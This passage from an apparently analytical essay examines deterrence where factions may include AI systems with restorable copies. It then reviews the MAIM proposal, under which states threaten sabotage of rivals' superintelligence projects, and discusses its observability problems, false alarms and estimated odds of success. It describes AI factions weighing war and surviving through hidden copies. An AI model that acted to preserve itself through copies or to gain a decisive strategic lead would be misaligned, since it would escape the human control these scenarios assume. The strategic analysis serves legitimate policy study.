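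The essay accepts the main point and extends it to states. Deterrence depends on how easily a rival can threaten what a decision-maker values. A democracy that cares about its citizens would need near certainty before it attacked. A government that cares less about them, or an AI that mainly values the distant future, would accept worse odds. The essay adds that once machines do most of the work, even a human government has less practical reason to protect its people and might take more risks in a crisis.

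But the reply assumes that the attacker destroys the enemy completely, which is very hard if the enemy can restore itself too. Suppose the enemy has 20 stored copies and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only 12%. If the attacker gains *G* only by destroying every copy, its average gain falls to 0.12*G*. With *L* at 0.1*G* and ten hidden forces, the attacker then needs a *p* above 0.88, whereas any value was enough under the reply's assumption. This too is an inference, but it suggests that restorability makes war less useful as well as less frightening.

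How far the gain falls depends on what the attacker wants. A faction that destroyed most of its rival's industry could rebuild faster and keep its lead permanently, even if a few copies of the rival survived. *G* then stays high while *L* is low, so deterrence is weak. If the attacker instead wants to ensure that the rival never returns, the attack fails if copies survive.

Copies may also make a faction less likely to launch on warning, because an AI that expects to survive can wait to see whether the warning is real. A government that could lose everything in ten minutes has a strong reason not to wait. Copies help in this way only if the faction also expects to keep enough weapons or industry to protect its interests. If people control the decisions of a mixed faction, *L* should stay high, because they cannot be restored from copies.

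### Sabotage as deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on hidden weapons, but one proposal for preventing a race to superintelligence depends on visible targets. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that only the rival controlled. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

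Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by preventing an advantage, whereas nuclear deterrence works by punishing an attack. MAIM therefore needs no second strike, but it does need targets that rivals can find and damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such targets exist because the data centres for advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. To keep the arrangement stable, they want countries to explain what would provoke sabotage, allow inspections and avoid protecting their projects too heavily.

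Hiding AI projects makes deterrence less stable, the opposite of its effect with nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that deterrence through threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects become resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack remains, which would be dangerously unstable. A country that hides its data centres to protect them might therefore make war more likely.

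Visibility alone may not be enough for deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that deterrence plans assume rivals can detect dangerous progress early enough to stop it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that a nuclear attack is a clear line to respond to, whereas AI develops gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, which they think would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise line, as the American threat to respond to a severe cyberattack does.

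AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether countries would recognise the line. Satellites can count buildings and estimate their power, but a new algorithm has no heat signature. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing than they expected. If each side thinks the other may attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

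False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of attempting a breakthrough in any year, and an intelligence service detects 90% of real attempts but raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only 27% of its alarms would be real, so a country that acted on every alarm would usually sabotage a harmless project. Inspections could improve those odds, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja treat them as part of deterrence.

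In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The figures are his own judgements, but they show how a threat can be likely to fail even when each step it depends on is likely to happen.

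MAIM and nuclear deterrence could coexist if rivals hid their weapons and kept their computers in view. An idle weapon gives off little heat, so it is easier to hide than a large data centre, which gives off a great deal. None of these papers proposes the combination in those terms. But a rival might fear that the visible computers were being used to learn how to find its hidden weapons, and satellites could not show whether they were, since the buildings would look the same either way.

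Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to be useful for some years, until countries can move to a more stable arrangement. At technological maturity it would have little left to prevent, because neither faction could gain a decisive lead from further research. Each would then have to rely on its surviving weapons to deter the other.
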